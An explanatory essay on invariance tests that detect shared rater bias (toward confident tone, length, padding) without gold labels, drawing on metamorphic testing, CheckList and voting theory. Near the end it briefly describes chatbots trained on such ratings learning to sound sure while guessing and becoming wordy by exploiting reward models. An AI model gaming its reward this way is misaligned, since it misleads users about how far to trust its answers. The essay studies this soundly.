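# Testing raters by editing features that should not affect their ratings

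## What an invariance test is and where the idea comes from

An invariance test is a way to find errors in the judgements of people, or of models that stand in for them, when nobody has the correct answers. The tester changes a feature of an item that should not affect raters' judgements, then measures whether those judgements change.

Suppose a company pays raters to judge whether its chatbot's answers to history questions are correct. A researcher takes 200 of the answers and writes a hedged version of each ("I think the Peace of Westphalia was in 1648, though I may be misremembering") and a confident version ("The Peace of Westphalia was in 1648"). Both versions make the same historical claims. Half of the raters, picked at random, judge whether the hedged answers are correct, and the other half do the same for the confident ones. Say the raters mark 62% of the hedged answers correct and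 71% of the confident ones (the figures are invented). If the gap is too large for chance, something is wrong with the ratings, and the researcher can tell this without checking whether any of the answers are correct.

### Raters, labels and agreement

Each answer in the example is an *item*, and a *rater* is a person or language model that judges items. The *target question* is what the rating should answer about the item, here "is this correct?". The researcher has to settle this question first, because a tone that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct may well affect whether it is pleasant to read. A *gold label* is an answer to the target question that people accept as correct, for instance because a historian has checked the date against the documents. With gold labels for all 200 answers, the researcher could count the raters' mistakes directly.

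Often there are no gold labels, because checking may cost too much or there may be nothing to check against. For example, chatbot developers collect large numbers of *preference labels*, which record which of two answers a rater likes better, and there is no record of the right preference to compare them with.

People tend to fall back on agreement among raters. Several raters judge each item, and whatever most of them choose becomes the item's label, which is called *majority voting*. It works well when the raters' mistakes are independent. If five raters each get a random fifth of the items wrong on a yes-or-no question, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong on the same item, which happens about 6% of the time. If all five instead get the *same* fifth wrong, because they all mistake a confident tone for knowledge, the majority is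 wrong on 20% of the items, just like a single rater. Yet these raters agree with one another on every item, whereas any two raters with independent errors agree on only 68%, so choosing the group with higher agreement would produce less accurate labels.

An error that pushes most raters in the same direction is a *shared bias*. Hiring more raters does not remove it.

Software engineers met the same difficulty in N-version programming, where separate programmers write the same program from one specification and a vote settles any disagreement between the versions. The vote improves reliability only if programs developed independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 versions by 27 programmers and a million automated tests for each version. They rejected independence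 for their problem at the 99% confidence level, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Jack Ganssle, editor of the newsletter *The Embedded Muse*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the individual versions as extremely reliable, but they still found more inputs on which several versions failed together than they had expected. This was one experiment on one programming problem, but raters who share a language and an instruction sheet also have many opportunities to make mistakes on the same items.

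### The edit and the shift

Agreement compares several raters on one version of an item. An invariance test compares the ratings of two versions. Write $x$ for an item, $e(x)$ for its edited version, and $y(x)$ for the correct answer to the target question. The edit is a *label-preserving edit* if

$$y(e(x)) = y(x).$$

The researcher need not know what $y(x)$ is, only that the edit leaves it alone. If $r(x)$ is the average rating that raters give to $x$, then the *shift* over $n$ items is

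$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[r(e(x_i)) - r(x_i)\big].$$

With the hedged answers as the originals, the shift in the example is +9 percentage points. The positive sign means that confidence raises the ratings. Since the correct label is the same for both versions, at least one of the two sets of ratings must be inaccurate (the next section gives the proof).

Analyzing the company's existing ratings would take less work than rewriting answers, but it would show little about whether tone affects the raters. Even if they marked confident answers correct more often than hedged ones, they may have been judging accurately. Someone who knows a date tends to state it flatly, so the confident answers may really be correct more often. Rewriting removes this explanation because every claim, true or false, appears in both tones.

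An invariance test is usefully paired with an edit that *should* change the label. Changing the date 1648 to 1658, for example, makes a correct answer incorrect, so its ratings should fall. Raters who mark everything correct without reading would pass every invariance test with a shift of zero, but they would fail the date test because their ratings would not fall.

An edit meant to preserve the correct label can easily change it. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, point out that common automatic methods replace a word with one close to it in a model's numerical representation of the vocabulary, where "good" and "bad" are often close together. A one-word swap can therefore reverse the opinion in a film review. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, built a collection of small edits for testing language models, from spelling mistakes to negation and dialect.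 For their classification tasks, people labeled each edited text without seeing the original's label, to check whether the correct label had changed.

### Metamorphic testing

The method comes from software engineering, where a *test oracle* is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no test oracle. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) explains how to test them anyway, using the example of a program that computes sines. The program returns −0.5365 for sin(12), and few people could say offhand whether that is right. But trigonometry guarantees that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so the tester runs the program again on π − 12 and compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, the program has a fault. The tester can find the fault without knowing the true value of either sine, but the comparison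 doesn't show which output is wrong.

In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the technique under that name. They thought it wasteful that testers usually learn nothing more from a test once a program passes it, although the program may still contain errors. They proposed deriving new tests from the old ones. One of their examples is a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. It correctly solves one system of three equations, and substituting the solution back into the equations confirms it. Chen and colleagues then swap the second and third equations. This doesn't change the solution, but the program now reports that there is none.

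Such a *metamorphic relation* typically specifies how the second input is derived from the first and how the two outputs should compare. For the sine program, the second input is x₂ = π − x₁ and the outputs should be equal. *Metamorphic Testing*, a later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), does not count running several versions of a program on one input and comparing the results, because the input never changes. Majority voting is excluded for the same reason, since it compares ratings of the same input. An invariance test changes the input, so it can reveal errors that a vote hides.

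Metamorphic testing does not find every error, because metamorphic relations are necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input and a program that adds 0.1 to every correct sine both satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Similarly, if raters are too harsh on the hedged and confident versions by the same amount, the shift in ratings is zero and the test misses the error.

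Software testers therefore use several different relations. The relation sin(−x) = −sin(x) catches the program that adds 0.1, but misses the one that always returns 0. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites a study of six programs in which, on average, three to six varied relations exposed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could have detected. This result is encouraging for programs with precise specifications, but it gives no estimate of how many edits would expose most of the biases in a group of raters.

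### CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, extended the idea to language models in a testing method called CheckList. They introduced the name "invariance test" in this sense, for a test in which the tester makes a change to a text that should not alter its label and checks that the model's prediction stays the same. They used unlabelled tweets to airlines to test commercial systems that classify the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral. In one tweet, they changed the destination from Cuba to Canada, which should not affect how pleased the writer sounds. A system failed an item if its prediction changed and the probability it assigned also moved by more than 0.1.

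CheckList also contains *directional expectation tests*, in which the edit should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The table gives the percentage of items that each company's system failed.

| Edit | Expected result | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
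| Swap a place name | No change | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Swap a person's name | No change | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 |
| Add a random link or user name | No change | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | Not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |

These systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the percentages don't indicate how current systems perform, but the test design is less dated. Another of the tasks shows that whether a change of name preserves the label depends on what the rater has to decide. The model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. Replacing "Hillary Clinton" with "Nicole Perez" in both questions leaves the answer as it was, but replacing a name in only one should make them different questions. A version of the language model BERT failed on 11.8% of pairs when the same name changed in both questions and on 35.1% when a name changed in only one.

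All three commercial systems correctly classified sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the systems are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests."

Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, including GPT-4. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation. When Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the violations by hand, they found that a large share were false alarms, and they attributed most of these to the method's limits when the inputs are ordinary language. In the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), one relation described as reasonable for a sentiment classifier is that swapping a word for its synonym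 should not change the label. Unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem, this relation is a judgement about English, and some supposed synonyms will break it.

### When the raters are people

CheckList tests a model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. Researchers can test a group of raters in the same way, though the test needs some redesign to work on people. Social scientists had long tested people this way in job-application experiments and in matched-guise studies of how listeners judge accents. Ribeiro and colleagues list annotator biases among the problems that CheckList cannot address directly, since it tests the model and not the people who labelled its data.

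Human raters remember earlier answers. A tester can show a model the hedged answer, then restart it and show it the confident one, but a person who marked the hedged answer wrong ten minutes ago may recognise the claim and repeat the verdict to be consistent, which would hide a bias. The example at the start used two groups of raters for this reason. One group may happen to be stricter than the other, so the researcher has to assign people at random and needs more of them.

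Raters also tire, and they probably read the 150th answer less closely than the tenth. If the confident versions come late in the session, the measured shift will include the effect of fatigue. Shuffling the order removes most of this effect. It is harder to keep raters from guessing the study's purpose. A rater who sees a run of oddly timid answers, or two versions of the same answer, may realize that the study is about tone and then correct for it or give the ratings the researcher seems to want. Showing each rater only one version of an item, mixed in with unedited material, makes the purpose less obvious, but some raters may still guess it.

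Nor are people consistent from one day to the next. If a sine program that always gives the same output for the same input breaks a valid relation once, it has a fault. One rater who changes one verdict may only have been in two minds, so the evidence has to come from the average over many items and raters. (A model that picks its words partly at random has the same trouble.)

Perhaps the largest difference between testing models and testing raters is who can judge whether an edit changed the label. Otmakhova and colleagues were testing models, so they could rely on the people who relabelled the texts to decide this. When the raters themselves are being tested, asking them is circular, because people who mistake confidence for accuracy may sincerely report that the more confident version is more correct. Researchers then have to argue that an edit preserves the label from the target question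 and what the edit did to the text.

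## Why a shift reveals a shared bias without correct labels

A label-preserving edit leaves an item's correct value unchanged, so if the two versions get different average ratings, at least one average must be wrong. A simple model of how ratings arise shows what else must be true for this difference to reveal a shared bias, and why collecting more ratings of unedited items would not reveal it.

### How the true value cancels

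Suppose that the rating which rater $j$ gives to version $v$ of item $i$ is a sum of four parts:

$$r_{ijv} = q_i + B_v + u_{jv} + \varepsilon_{ijv}$$

The true value $q_i$ is the rating a perfect rater would give. $B_v$ is the bias raters share towards version $v$. Rater $j$'s own bias, $u_{jv}$, is the difference between that rater's total bias towards version $v$ and the shared bias, so it averages zero over all raters. The noise $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ covers whatever would make the same rater score the same text differently on another day. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, so the average rating is the share of raters who answer yes.

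Averaging over many raters removes the last two parts. Write $q_i'$ for the true value of the edited version, and $B_o$ and $B_e$ for the shared bias on the original and the edited version. The difference between the two averages is then

$$(q_i' + B_e) - (q_i + B_o) = (q_i' - q_i) + (B_e - B_o).$$

If the edit preserves the label, then $q_i' = q_i$, so the true value cancels without anyone needing to know it, leaving $B_e - B_o$. If this difference isn't zero, at least one of the two biases isn't zero.

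The shift also sets a minimum for the raters' errors. In the history example, raters accepted 62% of the hedged answers and 71% of the confident ones. Whether an answer is true or false, a change in the share of raters who accept it changes the error rate on that answer by the same amount. So if the gap is not luck, the error rates in the two tones add up to at least 9 percentage points, and at least one is 4.5% or more. Both could be exactly 4.5%. For example, if 133 of the 200 answers are correct, the raters' only errors could be rejecting 9 correct answers in the hedged tone and accepting 9 incorrect ones in the confident tone.

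This subtraction is impossible if each item is rated in only one version, however many ratings there are. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows this for model judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. A natural statistical model gives each answer a quality $\theta$, adds a bonus $c$ if the answer is elaborate ($x = 1$) rather than terse ($x = 0$), and estimates both from the judge's choices. But the choices depend only on the sum $\theta + cx$. If the analyst lowers $c$ and raises the quality of every elaborate answer by the same amount, the predicted choices don't change. The choices alone therefore can't distinguish a judge biased toward elaboration from one that correctly judges the elaborate answers to be better.

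Xu and colleagues measured how much the fit to the data worsened as they moved $c$ away from its estimate. It did not worsen in any of the 48 sets of comparisons, even when they collected 26 times as many comparisons. They then analysed sets that contained each answer in a terse and an elaborate form, and required the two forms to have the same quality. With this requirement, the fit did worsen as $c$ moved away from its estimate, and it worsened more sharply as the number of answers grew from 8 to 40.

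Correcting for length without such pairs assumes that length is unrelated to quality. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, longer summaries tend to be better. When Xu and colleagues applied the correction there, the share of the truly best summaries they recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

### The premises, and what fails without them

To conclude from a shift that raters have a bias towards a particular feature, a tester needs four premises:

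1. The edit preserves the correct label.
2. The edit changes only the feature that the tester names.
3. Chance decides which raters see which version.
4. The shift is larger than noise would produce.

An experiment by Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, comes close to meeting all four. They took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference, and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755 with material such as repeated headings and summaries. Each of 458 evaluators scored the quality of one review on a seven-point scale, with the original or padded version assigned at random. The originals averaged 3.73 and the padded versions 4.29, a shift of +0.56.

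If an edit changes the correct label, the term $q_i' - q_i$ remains after the subtraction, and the raters may be judging correctly. For example, "The treaty dates from around 1650" is a fair answer about a treaty of 1648. If a rewriter removes the hedge, the answer becomes "The treaty dates from 1650", which is wrong, so its ratings should fall. Testers often assume that their edits preserve the labels. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only spelling and punctuation and assumed that the original labels still applied, without verifying this for each text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used human raters as a check. It added markers, such as appeals to authority, to answers whose text otherwise stayed identical. The human raters' average scores changed by at most 0.30 points, while a model judge's score fell by 1.56 points for one type of marker. This is good evidence that the model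 is biased, but the check would not help if the human raters were being tested.

An edit may change something besides the named feature. If the correct label stays the same and the ratings move, the raters have still made errors, but the tester may have misidentified the bias behind them. For example, confident versions are usually shorter than hedged ones, so the raters may be responding to brevity rather than confidence.

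Random assignment matters because some raters are stricter than others. In a separate analysis, Goldberg and colleagues fitted a model with a quality for each review, an offset for each evaluator and noise. Their estimates imply that evaluators' offsets have a standard deviation of about half a point, which is close to the shift that padding caused. If lenient evaluators had been free to pick the long reviews, they could have produced much of that shift without any bias towards length.

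The model has no term for shared bias, since the offsets centre on zero. If every evaluator gave long reviews an extra half point, the model would include that half point in "objective quality". The experiment compared two versions of the same review, so it detected this bias in evaluators from the same conference.

By the same estimates, the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so one evaluator's 4 and another's 5 could differ by chance alone. Goldberg and colleagues checked their result by randomly reshuffling the evaluators between the two versions 20,000 times. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as theirs less than once in 10,000 times.

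### Why more raters can make the error worse

Suppose each rater accepts a false claim with probability 0.6 if its tone is confident and 0.4 if its tone is hedged. For a given tone, the raters judge independently. The table gives the probability that a majority accepts the claim.

| Number of raters | Confident tone | Hedged tone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
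| 101 | about 0.98 | about 0.02 |

The gap grows from 20 percentage points with one rater to about 37 with five and 69 with twenty-five. With 101 raters, the tone almost entirely determines the label. If a company hired more raters because its current ones disagreed, its labels would become more consistent, but the confident falsehoods would also pass more reliably.

The raters' agreement barely reveals their shared bias. On a batch of false claims, half in each tone, two raters give the same verdict 52% of the time, compared with 50% if each accepted half the claims at random. The correlation between their errors is only 0.04.

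The usual case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the majority vote of a larger group is more likely to be correct, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that votes are not necessarily independent just because voters do not influence one another. A secret ballot stops influence, but voters may still see the same misleading evidence, think in the same language or sit in the same hot room. Common causes like these, including the tone of a claim, make voters more likely to err together.

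The theorem still doesn't apply if an analyst treats confident claims separately. Within that class, the raters in the example are independent, but they are wrong about false claims 60% of the time, so the theorem's other condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a general tension. The more common causes an analyst holds fixed to make votes independent, the more likely it is that most voters go wrong in some of the resulting cases.

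The damage depends on how often this happens. Suppose 30% of a batch of false claims sound confident and the rest sound hedged. A single rater is then wrong on 46% of the batch, slightly better than chance. A majority of 1,001 such raters would be wrong on about 30% of the claims, the confident ones. If their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. *Odds Law* (2026) contains a proof that if shared circumstances sometimes push the whole group below chance, the error of a majority vote cannot fall below a floor, however many voters take part.

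A shift of the same size can also be harmless to a majority vote. If both acceptance rates are lowered by 0.2, raters accept a false claim with probability 0.4 in the confident tone and 0.2 in the hedged one. The shift is still 20 points, and the correlation between raters' errors is about 0.05, much as before. But a majority of 25 now accepts only 15% of the confident falsehoods and almost none of the hedged ones, and adding raters drives both figures towards zero. The average rating would still differ by 20 points between the two tones. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) attributes the general point to Krishna Ladha, who showed in 1993 that majorities can differ greatly in accuracy even when the correlation between pairs of voters is the same.

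In actual panels of model judges, the correlations can be much higher. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts the number of judges $k$ and the average correlation $\bar\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

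$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

For the nine models this comes to 2.18, and adding more models at the same correlation could not raise it above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli treated the choice of most of 100 human annotators as correct, so these figures exclude any mistake the models shared with that majority.

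### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have long estimated raters' accuracy without correct labels, using the pattern of the raters' agreements. The classic method for crowd workers, the Dawid–Skene model, treats workers' errors as independent given the correct label, as *Snorkel* (2017) notes. Medical researchers make a similar assumption when they compare diagnostic tests and none of the tests is definitive. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, the estimates of accuracy were biased wherever the assumption was false, though they were still better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. Shared bias is likely to inflate such estimates, because according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a general positive correlation would make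 the tests look more accurate than they are.

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption. It models the scores from a panel of model judges as the result of both true quality and hidden factors that several judges share, such as a taste for long answers. This reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with a majority vote. But the scores alone do not show which factor is quality. By default, *CARE* takes quality to be the factor that explains most of what the judges' scores have in common, and it suggests using a small set of human-rated examples where that is doubtful. If length influenced the judges more than quality did, the default rule would pick length instead of quality.

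### Opposite tastes and a few extreme raters

A shift is an average over raters, so groups of raters who behave quite differently can produce the same shift. If half the raters add two points for a confident tone and the other half subtract two, every rater is biased but the shift is zero. A test for *shared* bias should give this result, because these biases also cancel when a large group's ratings are averaged.

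A few raters with a strong bias are harder to distinguish from many raters with a weak one. Suppose that a fifth of the raters accept every confident claim and reject every hedged one, while the others ignore tone and accept half of all false claims. The overall acceptance rates for false claims are again 0.6 when the claims are confident and 0.4 when they are hedged. A panel of five drawn at random from a large pool will again accept them with probability 0.683 and 0.317 respectively. The bias harms the labels as much as in the original example, but most raters are unaffected by tone, and the company could solve the problem by removing the biased fifth. A shift in the average therefore shows that the ratings as a whole are biased. To show that most raters share the bias, the tester also needs several ratings from each person in each tone.

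Averaging over items can similarly hide the effect of an edit, because increases in some ratings may cancel out decreases in others. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) therefore reports both the average drop in a model judge's scores and the share of cases in which the score fell by more than two points.

### What the test cannot show

Since the true value cancels, the test does not show which version the raters judged correctly. Adding any constant to every $q_i$ and subtracting it from both $B_o$ and $B_e$ leaves the model's predicted ratings unchanged. Raters may be too generous to confident answers, too harsh on hedged ones, or both.

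Examiners face the same problem when they look for questions that are unfairly easy or hard for one group of candidates. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five questions, two of which are easier for one group than they should be given its ability. An analyst who wrongly takes the question that favors the group most as the fair benchmark will conclude that the group is abler than it is and that the other four questions are unfairly hard for it. This conclusion fits the candidates' answers as well as the correct one does. In the history example, a historian who checked a few dozen of the answers could begin to work out which tone the raters misjudge.

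Errors that are equal in both versions also cancel, so raters who all learned the wrong date for a treaty would still pass the test.

The test also finds only biases towards features that somebody thought to edit. The method of Zhao and colleagues can help, because it looks for shared factors without naming them in advance. In a set of peer review scores, one of the factors they found rose with the length of the review (a correlation of about 0.49). They do not claim that length caused this, but a tester could edit length next.

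### Does the tester need the gold label after all?

A sceptic may object that the method is circular. The tester would have to know the correct label to know that an edit preserves it, which would make the test unnecessary.

The tester has to know only that the original and edited answers should get the same label, which can be much easier than knowing what that label is. Someone who has never heard of the Peace of Westphalia can see that adding "You asked about the Peace of Westphalia" to an answer does not change whether its date is right. Metamorphic testing relies on the same kind of knowledge when it checks whether two sines are equal without knowing the correct value of either. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, tested people and model judges in this way, with altered answers and no correct labels, and found that both were vulnerable to the changes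 to various degrees.

The original and edited versions do not always have to be equally good for the test to reveal a bias. A padded peer review is arguably slightly worse than the original, because it wastes the reader's time. In that case $q_i'$ is below $q_i$, and accurate evaluators would have lowered their scores. The evaluators in the experiment by Goldberg and colleagues raised theirs by 0.56 points. Their bias towards length is therefore at least that large, provided that padding does not make a review better.

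The sceptic has a better case when the edit changes tone, unless the target question is only whether the date is correct. Readers can use "I may be misremembering" to judge how far to trust an answer. If the target question is which answer would be more useful to a student, an honest hedge may well improve an answer with a wrong date but may weaken one with a right date. The tester would then have to know which dates are right before deciding how the edit should affect the ratings.

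## How to decide which features should not matter

Whether a feature such as length or hedging should affect the ratings depends on the question the ratings are meant to answer. Stating a claim at greater length does not make it truer, so raters who judge truth should ignore length. Raters who judge usefulness may be right to prefer a long answer that explains more, or a short one that a busy reader will finish. The same shift towards long answers would therefore be a bias in raters judging truth, but may be justified in raters judging usefulness.

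### Three roles a feature can play

A feature can be part of what the raters judge, a cue to it, or neither, which is usually the case for typeface. It is part of what they judge if changing it alone can change the correct answer to the target question. It is a cue if it tends to go with the correct answer in ordinary items, but changing it alone cannot change that answer.

| Feature | Part of what raters judge if they are asked | Not part of it if they are asked | Why it may still be a cue |
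|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Which answer is more useful to someone in a hurry? | Is the claim true? | People who know a subject may have more to say |
| Confidence | Does the answer show how far to trust it? | Is the date correct? | People who know a date tend to state it flatly |
| Formatting | Which instructions are easier to follow? | Are the steps correct? | Careful writers may also take care over layout |
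| Author | Is the writer qualified to give this advice? | Is the proof valid? | Experts make fewer mistakes |

Some target questions leave the role open to dispute. Whether a post is offensive, for example, may depend on who wrote it.

A tester can usually tell whether a feature is part of what the raters judge by thinking about the target question. If it isn't, the tester needs evidence about the items to tell whether it is a cue, which helps predict the correct label, or an irrelevant feature. The answer can differ between collections. For example, longer answers might be more accurate when students write them but not when a chatbot does. An invariance test works for both cues and irrelevant features, because changing either one does not change the correct label.

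### Why correlation cannot settle the role

A tester cannot decide which features should matter just by checking which ones correlate with the correct label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of restaurant reviews to show that a feature can correlate with the label even when editing it would not change the label, and that editing a feature can change the label even when the two do not correlate.

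Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. In an invented set of 100 reviews, 40 praise pizza, 10 criticise pizza, 40 criticise sushi and 10 praise sushi. 80% of the pizza reviews are positive, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentence just as positive. Now suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". The word "delicious" then appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it doesn't correlate with sentiment. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the opinion in every review that contains it.

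Researchers call a correlation *spurious* if a model or rater should not rely on it. Eisenstein argues that defining such correlations meaningfully requires knowledge of the subject, such as knowing that a film review's sentiment does not depend on who acted in the film.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make the idea of "changing the label" exact with two probabilities. Let $X$ be a feature, $Y$ the correct label, and $Y(X = x)$ the label that an item would have if $X$ were $x$. The *probability of necessity* (PN) and the *probability of sufficiency* (PS) are

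$$\text{PN} = P\big(Y(X \neq x) \neq y \mid X = x,\ Y = y\big),$$

$$\text{PS} = P\big(Y(X = x) = y \mid X \neq x,\ Y \neq y\big).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an item would lose its label without the feature. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an item would gain the label if somebody added the feature. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" can have a high PN and a low PS. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Deleting "not" removes the contradiction in this example, but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence rarely produces one. Researchers had called both features spurious, but an invariance test is fair only for the director's name, because accurate raters would fail a test that deleted "not".

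Raters judging usefulness should often take length into account without relying on it alone. To find out whether they rely on it too much, a tester can keep the length fixed and vary the content, for instance by comparing two long answers, one of them mostly padding. The result then depends on what else varies. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a language model classifies one sentence as following from another because the two share most of their words. On pairs where the sentence did not follow, the model was right 56% of the time in one test set and 94% in another. The harder set contained constructions that were rare in the model's training data, so some of the model's errors there may have had little to do with shared words.

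A feature can also affect the correct label by one route and merely accompany it by another. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider how many "helpful" votes a product review receives. Their causal diagram, put into words, has these arrows:

- Enthusiasm leads a reviewer to write in more detail, and detail makes the review more helpful.
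- Enthusiasm also changes parts of the text that don't affect helpfulness, such as the number of exclamation marks.
- The type of product affects both enthusiasm and votes. Books may get warmer reviews, and people who buy books may click "helpful" more readily.

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor $f$ *counterfactually invariant* to a feature $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the text that would have existed if $Z$ had been $z$. A rater who met this condition for enthusiasm would have to ignore detail, because enthusiasm affects detail, and so would be worse at judging helpfulness. A tester should therefore choose a narrower feature, such as the exclamation marks, and expect the rating to stay the same when they change.

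Veitch and colleagues leave each analyst to judge which of these routes a rater may use in a particular application. The mathematics does not determine the answer. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise defines an invariance test by a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label.

### The case for raters who rely on cues

Raters whose ratings shift with an answer's tone have a reasonable defence. Suppose that 100 of the history answers are confident and 100 are hedged, and that 75 of the confident ones and 25 of the hedged ones are correct. A rater has one minute per answer, with no time to look anything up, and the rater's hunches about dates are right 60% of the time, whatever the tone. A rater who goes by hunches judges about 120 of the 200 answers correctly, while one who accepts every confident answer and rejects every hedged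 one judges 150 correctly. The rater should follow the tone even when it conflicts with a hunch, because a confident answer that seems wrong to the rater is still correct two times out of three.

Then a tester rewrites every answer in both tones. Tone is no longer related to who knew the date, so the rater who follows it is right only half the time. The defence is that the tester broke a link the rater had good reason to rely on, and then called the result a bias.

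Given this defence, testers cannot conclude from a shift that the raters would do better on ordinary items if they ignored the feature. But the invariance test reveals a pattern in the mistakes of the rater who follows tone. That rater still makes 50 mistakes on the original answers, rejecting 25 correct ones because they are hedged and accepting 25 incorrect ones because they are confident.

The instructions may also forbid raters from using a cue. If a company tells raters to judge the dates and ignore the tone, a rater who follows the tone has not done the job, even if they score well. The company could have measured tone with a short program. But it is fair to fault the rater only if raters have some way to comply, such as time to look up the date or permission to answer "cannot tell".

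Relying on a cue is also worse for a panel than for one person. Following the tone is the best rule for a rater working alone, but if 25 raters all follow it, their majority vote is still right on only 75% of the answers. If they follow their hunches instead and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 85% of the time.

The most serious problem arises when somebody trains a system on the ratings, because the system can learn to produce the cue without the quality that used to go with it. A chatbot rewarded for sounding sure can learn to sound just as sure when it is guessing. If all 200 answers are now confident and 100 of them are still correct, a rater who relies on tone accepts them all and is right half the time. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with length in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They report that human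 raters disproportionately favour longer answers, that reward models can exploit this tendency, and that models trained with those reward models become too wordy.

The defence also needs evidence that the cue correlates with quality, and the ratings cannot provide that evidence. In the preference data that Zhao, Cai and colleagues used, people chose the longer of two answers in 58% of pairs. The longer answers may have been better somewhat more often, or people may have just liked length.

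### Irrelevant variance in educational tests

In educational testing, the quality that a test is supposed to measure is called its *construct*. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is the part of the differences in scores that consistently comes from something else, such as features that should not matter. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) distinguishes irrelevant difficulty from irrelevant easiness. A history exam written in needlessly hard prose is irrelevantly difficult for poor readers, so their scores understate what they know. A question whose wording gives away the answer is irrelevantly easy for candidates who notice the clue. Among the history answers, a hedge that makes raters reject a correct date works like irrelevant difficulty, and a flat tone that makes them accept a wrong date works like irrelevant easiness.

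Messick allows for a version of the defence of cues. Whether a feature should matter depends on the purpose of the score. If a history exam is meant only to predict how candidates will do at something that itself requires reading, then reading skill is a legitimate part of the score. But if a school uses the same score to decide who knows history, reading skill distorts it, even if the score predicts well.

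Messick calls the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". Skill in explaining mathematics might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge. But the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics defines a broader ability called mathematical power, which includes communication as well as knowledge. In Messick's view, anyone who claims that a source of variance belongs to the construct must support the claim with evidence and argument.

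The same test result can be good or bad depending on which features should not matter. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, examined an automated scoring system for an assessment in which students describe how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project. The assessment measures skills such as collaboration, so they treated spelling, grammar and structure as irrelevant. They introduced random errors into 545 answers, and with 30% of the characters altered, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98 on a scale of 1 to 5. This is a good result for an assessment of collaboration, but such a small drop would be a serious fault in the scoring of a writing exam.

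### Instructions that fix a standard and instructions that ask for opinions

All of this assumes that the target question has a correct answer that does not depend on the rater. Some instructions make that assumption false. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call instructions *prescriptive* if they ask every rater to apply one written standard, and *descriptive* if they ask for each rater's own view. A social media company enforcing its content policy should give prescriptive instructions, while a researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ should give descriptive ones.

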